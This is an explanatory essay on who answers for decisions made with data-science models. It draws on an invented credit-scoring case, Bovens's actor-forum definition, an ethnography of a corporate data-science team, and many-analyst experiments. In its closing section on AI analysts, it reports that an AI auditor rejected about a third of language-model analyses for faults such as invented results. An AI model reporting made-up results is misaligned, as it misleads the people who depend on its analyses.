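# Accountability for data science decisions in organisations

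## What does it mean to answer for a decision made with a model?

Accountability for data science decisions concerns who must explain and justify an action that an organisation took based on a model's output, and who faces the consequences if the action was wrong. A model is a quantitative method that turns input data into an estimate, a score or a classification, such as the probability that a borrower will default or a label that marks an insurance claim as suspicious. Data scientists build models from records of past cases, but they rarely work alone. Managers set the goal, engineers supply the data, and domain experts, who know the relevant business, judge whether the results make sense. Vendors may sell part of the software. Front-line staff then act on the output, and in some organisations AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) do part of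 the analysis. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) names recruitment and credit scoring as fields in which holding someone to account is becoming more important and harder.

### A loan application, step by step

In an invented credit-scoring case, Marta, a self-employed electrician with eleven years in the trade, asks a bank for a loan of €8,000, and the bank turns her down. Practitioners call the steps from collecting data to acting on a model's output the pipeline, but the decisions that mattered in Marta's case began before the bank had collected any data.

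Two years earlier the head of consumer lending had decided to cut the bank's losses from unpaid loans. Setting such a goal is usually a senior manager's job. Before anyone could train a model, however, somebody had to define "losses" as something the bank's records show for each borrower. The data scientist and a credit-risk manager agreed to predict whether a borrower would fall 90 days behind on payments within two years. A customer who fell that far behind but later repaid in full counts as a default under this definition, but would have counted as a success if they had chosen to predict money the bank never recovered.

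Data engineers then extracted the records of past loans, and an analyst cleaned them. The records covered only people the bank had lent to, since it never learned whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. One field, "months in current job", was empty for the self-employed. The analyst filled the gaps with zeros so that the software would run, and told nobody. Next, the data scientist chose a type of model and trained it, using a program that adjusted the model's numerical weights until its outputs closely fitted the past cases. In the trained model, a short time in a job raised the predicted risk of default.

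The data scientist needed a metric, a number that summarises how well a model performs. The bank had kept 1,000 past loans out of the training data to test the model. The table sorts these loans by whether the borrower repaid and whether the predicted risk was 20 per cent or more, the level at which the bank would refuse a loan.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends refusal | 60 | 90 | 150 |
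| Model recommends approval | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that the model was right to flag, here 60 of the 150 recommended refusals, or 40 per cent. Recall is the share of cases worth flagging that the model flags, here 60 of the 100 defaults, or 60 per cent. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the model does not flag, here 810 of the 900 repaid loans, or 90 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model sorts correctly, here 870 of 1,000, or 87 per cent. Approving every applicant would have been 90 per cent accurate.

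Moving the cut-off improves some of these figures and worsens others. Suppose a cut-off of 12 per cent would flag 300 of the loans, of which 80 defaulted and 220 did not. Recall would rise to 80 per cent, while precision would fall to about 27 per cent and specificity to about 76 per cent. The bank would avoid 20 more defaults but turn away 130 more customers who would have repaid. Statistics cannot determine whether that is a good trade. At this bank, the credit-risk manager made that decision and set the cut-off at 20 per cent. In *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, a review of 93 core articles, Wieringa (2020) asks who in an organisation gets to decide which error rates are acceptable, and reports that project specifications often omit the balance between errors. Developers then have to notice that they are making a value judgement and raise it with others.

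A validation team that had not built the model checked that it was sound and fit for its purpose, and a risk committee approved it. When Marta applied, her score was 23 per cent and the loan officer's screen showed a recommendation to refuse. The officer could have overridden it but saw no reason to. Wieringa classes such a system as human-in-the-loop, because nothing happens without a person's consent. A human-on-the-loop system proceeds unless a person stops it, and a human-out-of-the-loop system runs with no oversight.

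An analytics team now compares predicted with actual defaults every month. Marta's case will never appear in that comparison because she didn't get a loan. Yet refusing her was a mistake. The analyst's cleaning rule had turned the blank on her form into a zero, and with the correct figure of eleven years, her score would have been 14 per cent.

Other banks would divide these steps differently, and a project may never write the division down. Urovi, Celebi and colleagues (2023) observe in *TAPS Responsibility Matrix* that data science projects typically lack guidance on the responsibilities of the people involved. The steps also don't run in a fixed order. As Wieringa points out, a test that exposes a mismatch between a product and its setting can send the team back to the plan.

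### Actor and forum

Marta wants the bank to answer for the refusal. Researchers who study algorithms mostly take their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever has the right to demand an explanation. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

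The word "accountability" grew out of bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to give him a count of what they owned. Now citizens expect the authorities to account to them instead. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the parts of this modern relation already in the Magna Carta of 1215. Clause 61 provided for a forum of twenty-five barons, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by the threat of military force.

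Much of what a bank might offer Marta falls short of this. A press release about responsible lending addresses the public, and no particular forum can question the bank about it. A letter that gives her score informs her without justifying the decision. If the bank can cancel a meeting whenever the questions become awkward, it has no obligation to answer them.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is only volunteering information. The sanction need not be imposed, and it can be a blocked decision or a ruined reputation as well as a fine. It can also come from outside the forum. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister,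 and a bank's internal auditors can have much the same relationship with its board. Kun also treats sanctions as essential and adds a further step, changes to the system, arguing that the purpose of looking back is to improve later conduct.

Bovens's relation between actor and forum applies well enough inside a bank, although he was writing about the institutions of the European Union and a bank has no close counterpart to voters and parliaments. In Kun's example, a manager who reviews the work of AI developers is their forum. The same manager is an actor when answering to the board, and the whole bank is an actor when answering to a regulator or a court.

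Whoever takes up Marta's complaint must first decide whom to hold accountable, and Bovens describes four options. A regulator can address the bank as a legal entity and leave it to find out which employee did what. It can start at the top, so that the chief risk officer takes the blame in public and questions subordinates in private. It can hold any member of the organisation answerable for the whole, which Bovens considers hard to reconcile with modern moral intuitions. He argues that in the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, it makes a substantial difference whether someone was the director who ordered secret accounts or a statistician who was only processing data. Finally, it can judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens thinks this is the most morally adequate option, but it requires somebody to establish what each person contributed.

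Wieringa adapts the relation to algorithmic systems mainly by including more people, forums and stages. Decision makers, developers and users all have to explain and justify what they did, to forums inside and outside the organisation, over the whole life of the system. Wieringa calls the result a networked account, which may cover one aspect of the system (modular) or all of it (integral). At the planning stage, the bank should explain why it needed a model at all, which alternatives it rejected and whose values shaped the design. Once building has begun, it should also explain whether past loans are a fair guide to future applicants, how the team tested the model and what they changed as a result. Later, the bank should be able to show that the model in use still matches its specification.

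Bovens's list of elements has no separate entry for the standard by which the forum judges, but later definitions include one. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (2023) lists standards among seven features of accountability, and *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, treats the relation as incomplete without them. In Marta's case, the refusal was correct under the bank's own lending policy, because 23 is more than 20, but wrong under the standard that a lender should decide on accurate information about the applicant. Different forums may well choose different standards, a difficulty that Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

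### Cause, duty, blame and liability

"Who was responsible?" can mean several things besides "Who must answer?". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish four senses of the word: causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility.

They suggest a test from legal theory for causal responsibility. Something causes an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce that outcome. The zero in the blank field, the weight the model gave to time in a job, the 20 per cent cut-off and the officer's acceptance of the recommendation were together enough for Marta to be refused. If any one of these had been missing, the others would not have been enough. So the analyst, the data scientist, the risk manager and the officer all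 helped to cause the refusal, but the test does not rank their contributions.

One component's effect on a decision can also be masked by other components. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied recommender systems in which nine separate components propose films or products and later stages merge and rank the proposals. One user's list of ten left out *Mary Poppins*. Switching off one particular component didn't change this, and neither did switching off three others together. Switching off all four put the film in sixth place. The first component had never proposed the film, but it had been supporting the film's competitors. Across 258,809 such cases, removing one component at a time detected at most 7.45 per cent of the instances in which a component bore responsibility by the paper's measure. The audit covers only technical causes, not intent or liability.

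Role responsibility is the set of tasks and duties that come with a position. The risk manager's role included setting the cut-off, but nobody was assigned to check how the bank treated blank fields. *What's my role?* (2024) lists unassigned responsibilities as one way roles go wrong, along with duplicated and uncommunicated ones.

Porter and colleagues hold that a person deserves moral blame only if they caused the outcome, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The analyst clearly could have chosen otherwise, but it is less certain that they could have foreseen the consequences. An analyst who knew that the blanks belonged to the self-employed, and that time in a job would feed into the score, is more open to blame than one who received an unlabelled column of numbers.

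Legal liability has its own conditions, which vary with the area of law. Porter and colleagues list four for negligence in common-law countries: a duty of care towards the claimant, a breach of that duty, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind that the duty covers. Even if the bank refused Marta unfairly, she may have no claim in negligence, because a court would first have to find that the bank owed her a duty of care. Someone who did nothing wrong can also be liable, as when an employer must pay for an employee's civil wrongs under vicarious liability.

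A person can be accountable in Bovens's sense even if none of this applies to them. The head of consumer lending never saw the blank field and may deserve no blame for it, but can still have to explain the refusal to the board. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, note that organisations and laws may designate people as accountable because of their rank, their money or their ability to give explanations. They also hold that being to blame for a harm is almost always enough to make someone an accountable actor, and that suffering the harm is almost always enough for a place in the forum. Usage varies across the field. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for deserving blame, and Urovi and colleagues define accountability as crediting or charging someone for an action that belongs to their role.

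Transparency also differs from accountability. The bank could publish the model's code and weights and the table of errors, and Marta would still have nobody to question. Bovens counts openness as a precondition of accountability because a forum needs information, but openness alone does not lead a particular forum to scrutinise the decision. Wieringa adds that seeing a system's inner workings does not reveal why anyone considered it good enough to use, or who made that decision.

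Suppose, then, that the bank is entirely open and the regulator questions everyone involved. The data engineer can say where the records came from, and the analyst can say why blanks became zeros. The data scientist can defend the choice of model. The risk manager has reasons for the 20 per cent cut-off, the validation team has its test results, and the loan officer followed the policy. Every one of these explanations may be honest and competent, but none of them answers the regulator's question, which was why the bank refused Marta and whether it should have. To answer that, someone would have to know that her form had a blank in it, that the blank became a zero, that the zero raised her score, and that the increase put her over the cut-off. Nobody at the bank knew all of that when it refused her. Bovens writes that the conduct of organisations is often the product of "fatherless traditions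 and orphaned decisions", and scholars call the difficulty of finding the answerable person among so many contributors the problem of many hands.

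## Who makes the decisions inside a corporate data science project?

At Marta's bank, every decision had an obvious owner, though nobody saw how the decisions fitted together. In real companies, ownership is often less clear, and outsiders rarely get to watch. Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, describe one company from the inside. Samir Passi, then a researcher at Cornell University, worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017 at a multi-billion-dollar US e-commerce and media company, called DeepNetwork in the paper. A central team of eight to eleven data scientists served the more than 100 businesses the company owned. Passi led two of the team's projects, but the paper is about two others. The fieldwork included more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers, analysts and executives, and produced over 400 pages of notes.

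Because Passi worked on the data science team, its members discussed their technical troubles openly. Business staff hesitated to criticise the team in front of Passi and would say things like "your team did its best", so their real complaints may have been sharper than the ones in the paper. The fieldwork also took place before companies had large language models (AI systems trained on vast amounts of text) to help write and run analyses. More recent studies show which findings still hold.

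### Predicting which customers will leave

DeltaTribe, a DeepNetwork subsidiary, sold online customer-management services to thousands of businesses, including medical, dental and veterinary ones. It wanted to know which customers were about to cancel, or "churn", and two data scientists built competing models. David used two years of monthly records showing which services each customer had switched on. Max used daily records of what customers did on the platform, but he had much less history because the company overwrote these records every day. By the team's measure, David's model was about 20 per cent accurate and Max's about 30 per cent, and Martin, the director of data science, was disappointed in both.

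"Accuracy" here meant the share of flagged customers who went on to cancel, which is normally called precision and can differ greatly from accuracy in the usual sense. If 5 per cent of customers cancel, a model that flags nobody is 95 per cent accurate in the usual sense, while a list on which 30 per cent cancel is six times better than picking names at random. The staff may not have agreed on the meaning. Daniel, the team's project manager, complained that when business people heard "90 per cent accuracy" they thought it meant 90 per cent confidence that the named customers would leave. They were about right if accuracy meant precision, so his objection makes sense only if he meant accuracy in the usual sense. Parth, a business analyst at DeltaTribe, had expected 80 or 90 per cent and said the real figure "shattered" his expectations.

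The team came to view its models more favourably, although they never improved much. The data scientists argued that customers leave for reasons that no database records, such as a boss telling them to cancel, so a few correct predictions were better than none. The team also stopped labelling each customer as likely to churn or not. Instead, it calculated a probability for each customer and gave the business a list with those most likely to leave at the top. Martin said openly that this was a way to "deemphasize the 30%".

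A ranked list is useful because someone with time for fifty phone calls can start at the top. Its probabilities are also harder to prove wrong than a label such as "likely to churn", which is visibly mistaken if the customer stays. When a customer with a 40 per cent probability of leaving stays, that doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. To find out whether the probabilities were accurate, somebody would have to count how many of the customers rated at about 40 per cent left.

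When the team presented its results in June 2017, the business analysts called them useful within minutes. Performance figures came up once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody looked at any individual customer's account. A list of the inputs that carried most weight in the models, such as how much a customer used the platform, convinced the analysts because the business already watched these things. Parth asked why one factor that DeltaTribe considered important ranked low, and Daniel replied that the company might already be handling it so well that it no longer predicted who would leave. That is possible, but if a low rank can be credited to the company's good work, no ranking of a familiar factor could count against the model. The analysts agreed to run a pilot to see whether acting on the list reduced cancellations, which could test whether the list was useful but not whether Daniel's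 explanation was true.

The two sides also wanted different things from the model. Jasper, DeltaTribe's chief technology officer, wanted high recall first. The company contacted about 2,700 customers a month, and if they included all 500 of those likely to cancel, he said, "that's gold for me". Cutting the list to 1,000 could come later. The data scientists had tuned their models for specificity, to avoid wasting effort on customers who were not going to leave. They thought this would serve the business's two aims of keeping customers and saving resources. An invented example shows how much the two approaches can differ. Suppose 500 of 10,000 customers are about to cancel, and the company can have either of two lists.

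| | Long list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Customers flagged | 2,500 | 200 |
| Of these, about to cancel | 500 | 60 |
| Precision | 20% | 30% |
| Recall | 100% | 12% |
| Specificity | 79% | 98.5% |

The short list has better precision and specificity, but it misses 440 of the 500 customers the company is trying to keep. Jasper's target of 500 leavers among 2,700 contacts implies a precision of 19 per cent. So a model that disappointed the data scientists could have been what he wanted if its recall was high, but Passi and Jackson give no recall figure for either model. Jasper explained his preference to Passi in November, five months after the presentation. The people who tuned the model at DeltaTribe chose which errors to accept, believing they were doing what the business wanted, whereas at Marta's bank the credit-risk manager made that choice.

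### How a good lead became a credit score

The other project was for AutoServe, a subsidiary that sold "leads" to car dealers and lenders. Each lead contained the details of someone who wanted a car loan but had a poor credit score or a short credit history. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe what is evidently the same project under different pseudonyms, since the quotations and dates match. They study problem formulation, the work of turning a business goal into something a model can predict. The outcome a model predicts is its target variable. When nobody has recorded the outcome that matters, data scientists look for a proxy.

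AutoServe ultimately wanted to stop dealers from cancelling their subscriptions. The project manager took this to mean improving the quality of the leads, but colleagues disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, which meant a person the dealer could finance. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve their loan.

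That plan failed for lack of data. Few dealers told AutoServe whom they had approved, and they had little incentive to start. The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence such approvals, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act prevented the company from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent. Applicants had no reason to give that consent to a company that did not lend money. Some of AutoServe's business partners supplied score ranges for about 100,000 people, a tenth of the leads, but the ranges differed between partners. One might use 476 to 525 where another used 451 to 500 and 501 to 550. The business analysts then pointed out that market research, and to some extent word of mouth, suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. Using that threshold, the team could put almost everyone into one of two groups, and the model's task became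 to predict whether a person's score was above 500.

Each of these substitutions was reasonable, but together they changed what would happen to applicants. With the matching model, someone with a score of 480 might still have reached a dealer who had financed similar people before, but the threshold made the same person a bad lead for every dealer. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer. A model trained on dealers' past decisions would have reproduced any biases in those decisions, whereas a threshold might have introduced dealers to people they would otherwise have ignored. Which version is better depends on whether giving each person a chance matters more than correcting the dealers' habits. The staff did not debate this, and chose on the basis of the available data, the cost of getting more and the demands of the business.

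Data scientists in other fields work in much the same way. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen of them, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they choose what to predict. For example, a hospital may want to know which patients have the greatest "healthcare need", and a data scientist may settle for predicting the cost of their care. The interviewees started from whatever data they had, tried a target, looked at the results and tried another. They wanted a target that measured the right thing but was also simple, predictable, usable in other settings and feasible to produce with the resources they had. Sometimes they combined several outcomes into one, and sometimes they gave up on the project. Guerdan and colleagues classify AutoServe's change of target as "swapping", one of five common strategies. They view this improvising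 more favourably than a critic of AutoServe might, because it sometimes leads to good solutions that nobody would have planned. Still, a manager who sees only the final target cannot tell which alternatives the data scientist rejected, or whether it was because they measured the wrong thing or merely because they were hard to predict.

### The deleted leads

Max, who had worked on the churn models, was also the data scientist on this project. Early on, he noticed that more than 50,000 applicants for these loans earned over $5,000 a month. He could not see why they would need such a loan, suspected errors in the data and told a team meeting that he would have to fix them. Martin told him not to fix anything, and DeepNetwork's chief technology officer pointed out that people on good salaries can have large debts or a past bankruptcy. Because Max had mentioned his plan, these two senior colleagues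 were able to stop him from removing a large group of genuine customers.

The next problem was that the partners had recorded many people's scores as 476 to 525, which could put them on either side of 500. According to Passi and Barocas, the best models did only slightly better than a coin flip while these people remained in the data. Max tried several remedies and finally deleted every lead in that range. His model then reached an "accuracy" of 76 per cent, though this figure was again actually precision. He admitted that the solution was imperfect but argued that it was a good way forward.

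He had a reasonable technical reason. If a record gives only the range "476 to 525", it doesn't show whether the person scored above 500, so it can't be used to train the model or check its answers. But the 76 per cent accuracy figure excludes people in that range. In an invented example, AutoServe uses the model and it places 1,000 new people above 500. Of these, 700 have true scores outside the deleted range and 300 have true scores inside it. The model is right about 76 per cent of the 700 but only 55 per cent of the 300, who are much harder to classify.

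| True score | Placed above 500 | Correctly placed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside 476–525 | 700 | 532 | 76% |
| Inside 476–525 | 300 | 165 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 697 | 69.7% |

Dealers who had expected 240 bad leads in every thousand would receive 303. Max had left the difficult people, those between 476 and 525, out of the data, but AutoServe could not leave them out in practice. The model was meant for the nine-tenths of leads for whom the company had no credit information, so AutoServe could not know which of them fell in that range. Mistakes about people in that range also mattered most, because the company was trying to find people just above the threshold.

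Max could have answered for the deletion, since he knew what he had done and why. His manager, Martin, who had already overruled him once about the data, could call him to account, and so could the business team. In a way the team did, because its members found the results unimpressive and the explanation overwhelming, and refused to run even a pilot. So AutoServe had an actor, a forum and a consequence, which are all that Bovens's definition requires.

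But the argument was about how the model reached its decisions, which the business team wanted to know. Their project manager complained that they had received a slide presentation with some numbers and the name of a technique, and that the only real question they were asked was whether they liked the numbers. Max had used a neural network, a type of model whose individual outputs are very hard to explain, and he thought such explanations were unimportant. He said that a child learns to reply "hi" and nobody asks why. Martin offered to explain the general method and how the team had tested it, but he could not say why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84. He asked for "implicit trust" in the model until a pilot could verify it. They were arguing about the part of the project that was hardest to explain, while the deletion could have been explained in one sentence that any business analyst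 would have understood. Passi and Jackson don't say whether the slides mentioned the deletion.

People outside the company had even less chance of asking. Dealers could cancel their subscriptions if the leads were poor, but they would not have known about the deletion. An applicant whom the model wrongly placed below 500 might never have heard from a dealer. None of this happened, because the company halted the project after two more months without useful progress. The data scientist and the business analyst each explained the lack of progress without mentioning any decision made at the company. The data scientist blamed the data. The business analyst thought that his own side had perhaps expected "magic", and that the problem was too hard, since people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that never appear in a dataset.

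### Checking the work and questioning it

Passi and Jackson distinguish two ways colleagues assess a model. In algorithmic witnessing, data scientists retrace the technical steps and try to reproduce the results. The name comes from "virtual witnessing", a term in the history of science for the standard methods and written reports that allowed people to trust an experiment they had not seen. In deliberative accountability, people with different kinds of expertise examine the model together and weigh its results against what they know about the business, the customers and the origins of the data.

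A second data scientist could have rerun Max's code on the same data, obtained 76 per cent again, and confirmed his calculation. By going back far enough, they could also have found the step that removed the leads. But they would have needed more than technical skill to see how much those people mattered to the dealers. A business analyst knew that very well but was unlikely to read the code. Someone had to combine the two pieces of knowledge, and this happened when Max mentioned the high earners at a meeting.

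The churn presentation showed that bringing the right people together is not enough. The analysts there knew the customers well, but they used their knowledge mainly to check whether the model agreed with them. Passi and Jackson also saw people rely on reputation instead of asking questions. Business teams accepted results because a senior analyst or scientist had produced them, and data scientists trusted datasets from business analysts more than those from data engineers. Deliberative accountability is looser than accountability as Bovens defines it. It describes colleagues negotiating whether to trust a model, and it does not by itself require anyone to explain a choice or include outsiders in the discussion.

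DeepNetwork emphasised documenting its code but recorded far less about the judgements its data scientists made when they prepared data, selected models and constructed inputs. The researchers tried to change this during their time there by starting detailed records of projects and decisions. They urge companies to document data decisions, model choices and interim results, and to set aside resources for the work. For the deleted leads, a few lines would have been enough to record how many people Max removed, why, who agreed, and how the model performed beforehand. Established methods for keeping such records now exist, but the records are of little use unless someone in a position to object reads them.

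Clients may not know about the technical decisions they could object to. Kross and Guo (2021), in *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling*, interviewed ten data scientists in industry and academia who analyse data for clients. Clients helped to define the problem and saw the results, but they often called the technical work in between "magic" because they neither saw it nor understood it. Max's deletion happened during that middle stage. AutoServe's business analyst also used the word "magic", but the comparison is inexact because Kross and Guo did not study people who build predictive models for a living.

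In some newer projects, domain experts are much more closely involved. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-person team at a private US university, with whom one of the researchers spent twelve weeks in the summer of 2025. The team was building a chatbot based on a large language model to advise lecturers about teaching. No single number could show whether its advice was good, so the developers worked out the criteria with the university's teaching consultants. The consultants, the developers and another language model then all helped judge the chatbot's answers.

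This gave the experts a say that AutoServe's business team never had, but their involvement was hard to sustain. They grew tired of repetitive tasks, and some knew too little about AI to write usable criteria. When their input ran short, the developers turned to data augmentation, which artificially expands a small set of examples. Szymanski and colleagues also point out that a language model used as a judge can have the same biases as the model it is judging. The study followed a university team with a sympathetic client, so it cannot show how common such cooperation is in companies with sales targets. It suggests that people still negotiate what counts as good performance when they use language models, and that software now does part of the judging.

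### Who practitioners think should answer

People who work with AI systems disagree about who is responsible for the results. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies used AI in their core business. Ten of them wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Some were certain that the provider of an AI system was accountable for it, even if others had supplied the data or built the parts, while others thought that having so many contributors made accountability unclear. Opinions varied somewhat by job. Technical staff talked about risks in the system, while people in marketing or business development tended to see accountability as a matter for outside suppliers or the compliance department. Some departments regarded compliance as paperwork that distracted them from their real goals, and wanted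 another department to handle it.

One senior data analyst described a much clearer division. In sectors such as finance and insurance, the analyst said, reducing a model's bias can cost money, and the trade-off usually depends on which inputs the model uses. Analysts prepare several options, and senior leaders choose between them, mainly on profit. A board or a regulator could ask these leaders to defend their decision, but they can choose only from the options analysts give them. Other interviewees had noticed bias but felt unable to act, because they expected resistance or leaders had dismissed such concerns before. McCormack and colleagues interviewed data analysts but not machine learning engineers, who might have given a different account of where the choices are made.

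An AI engineer interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues said that a problem in ordinary software can be traced to, say, line 300 of a particular file, but that AI systems are probabilistic and it is difficult to "point the finger at someone" when they fail. That is a fair description of a neural network's weights, but not of the deletion at AutoServe, which a known person chose to make. Other interviewees raised harder cases. A machine learning engineer compared AI developers who use other people's components to Boeing blaming a supplier. A researcher asked whether a developer is still accountable for a model that has spent six months learning from new data.

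Some of the disagreement comes from confusing who can repair a system with who must answer for it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study of how people make sense of AI, one participant said that no one has "full accountability or understanding of the whole process". Another, speaking in 2021, agreed that responsibility did not necessarily lie with any particular group, but thought that only developers who knew the data pipeline could remove a system's bias. These views are compatible, because the point about developers concerns who can repair the system. A third participant, in 2023, made the stronger claim that developers cannot shift responsibility onto the data. That would make the data scientist's explanation for the failed project at AutoServe incomplete, because although the data was poor, people had decided what to use it for.

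Some developers also give other ethical principles priority over accountability. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about eight ethical principles. Each interview began with the few principles that the participant considered most relevant to their work. Accountability came up in 13 of the interviews, compared with 19 for reliability and safety and 17 for privacy and security. One participant said these principles could conflict, because finding out who was accountable for a failure might require sensitive information that the organisations involved did not want to share.

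Small businesses may have fewer people to share the responsibility with. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, workers say that they remain responsible even when AI has contributed to the analysis. They treat checking as part of releasing work, especially if someone outside the business will hold them to professional standards. One participant goes back to legislation and government reports, and in some workplaces colleagues share the reviewing. In these cases, the worker who accepts the responsibility can usually also check the result or hold it back.

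A data scientist in a large organisation may not have that power. Fest, Wieringa and Wagner (2022) discuss their research on data professionals in Dutch public bodies, including municipalities and the police, in *Responsible data science is a responsibility for all*. Fest objects to ethical frameworks that leave data scientists to protect every public value. Data scientists have considerable discretion, but they also have demanding managers, users who don't understand the technology and priorities that keep changing. Fest advises them to share their worries, be open about their limitations and hold managers and users to account as well. Max, for example, could have told the business team that he had no reliable test of the model near 500, and asked whether such a model was useful to them.

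## How far can one analytic choice change the outcome?

It is hard to tell from one company's project how much a step like Max's deletion matters, because companies rarely pay two teams to do the same work. Researchers have compared teams in this way using scientific data. In these many-analyst experiments, the organisers give many teams the same dataset and question, let each team work in its own way, and compare the answers. Differences between the answers come mainly from what the analysts did.

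### The same data in many hands

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 3,147 referees. The organisers expressed each answer as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31 per cent higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce, and nine did not.

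The teams disagreed less than that range suggests. Of the 29 estimates, 24 fell between 1.02 and 1.48, and the estimate of 2.93 had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Still, a football association that hired one of these teams at random would have had a 31 per cent chance of hearing that there was no significant relationship.

Much of the teams' freedom was in choosing which other facts to adjust for, such as a player's position, height or club, and they used 21 different combinations. One team leader suspected that adjusting for league and club had produced some of the non-significant results. The analysts then argued about whether that adjustment was defensible, since the data listed only each player's current club and many of the red cards dated from earlier in their careers. Neither the analysts' expertise, their initial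 beliefs nor the ratings they gave each other's methods explained the spread of answers, so a manager who accepted only the highly rated analyses would have seen much the same range.

*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) describes an experiment in which 70 teams received brain scans of 108 people who had made risky choices. The teams answered yes or no to nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams processed the scans in the same way. On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50 per cent. The strongest predictor of a "yes" was how smooth, or blurred, a team's final brain maps were, but it accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Some of this blurring came from steps with another purpose, such as correcting for head movement, so some teams probably influenced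 their answers unintentionally. The teams' underlying maps were more alike than their answers, and pooling the maps produced a significant consensus about which regions were active.

For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using the same surveys from 31 countries. The teams that produced numerical results ran 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter of these showed a significant negative effect, 17 per cent showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no significant effect. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable with these data in 12.

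The organisers then listed 107 decisions and characteristics that at least three teams had in common, from the choice of survey question to the software. These left unexplained 95.2 per cent of the variance, a measure of how spread out the results were. Because the teams had started from the same data, their choices could still account for the spread, but the listed ones were nearly useless for predicting what a team would find. Breznau and colleagues conclude that many analytic decisions are so small that researchers don't notice making them.

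Analysts sometimes agree more than this. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* covers 38 analyses of data from another kind of brain imaging. At least 80 per cent of the research groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a whole. They agreed less on hypotheses that had weaker support from earlier research.

### Different answers or different questions

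Some of the spread may come from teams answering different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the immigration experiment tested several hypotheses, because it offered two measures of immigration and six of policy support, in areas as different as pensions and housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data from the red-card experiment and challenged the sweeping conclusions many readers had drawn from it.

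Engzell's objection matters for judging social science, but it gives a company little reassurance. AutoServe's staff also began with a vague question, what makes a good lead, and how they made it precise determined which applicants counted as good.

A later dispute over the immigration data concerned a much smaller choice. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that researchers' own views on immigration had influenced their results. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but traced the finding to how the study had sorted teams by academic discipline. The analysis compared teams within each discipline, so a team alone in its category had no comparison and dropped out. The four teams excluded this way had results that contradicted the finding.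 When Auspurg and Brüderl put them back, the effect was no longer significant.

### AI analysts

Experiments with AI agents can test Engzell's objection, because the organisers can fix the question exactly and repeat the work thousands of times. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) told every AI analyst which quantity to estimate. They collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the red-card data, from four language models. A separate AI auditor rejected about a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results. The rest still reached opposing conclusions, even though the analysts had been given an exact question. On a question about television news and political opinions, they differed even on the direction of the effect.

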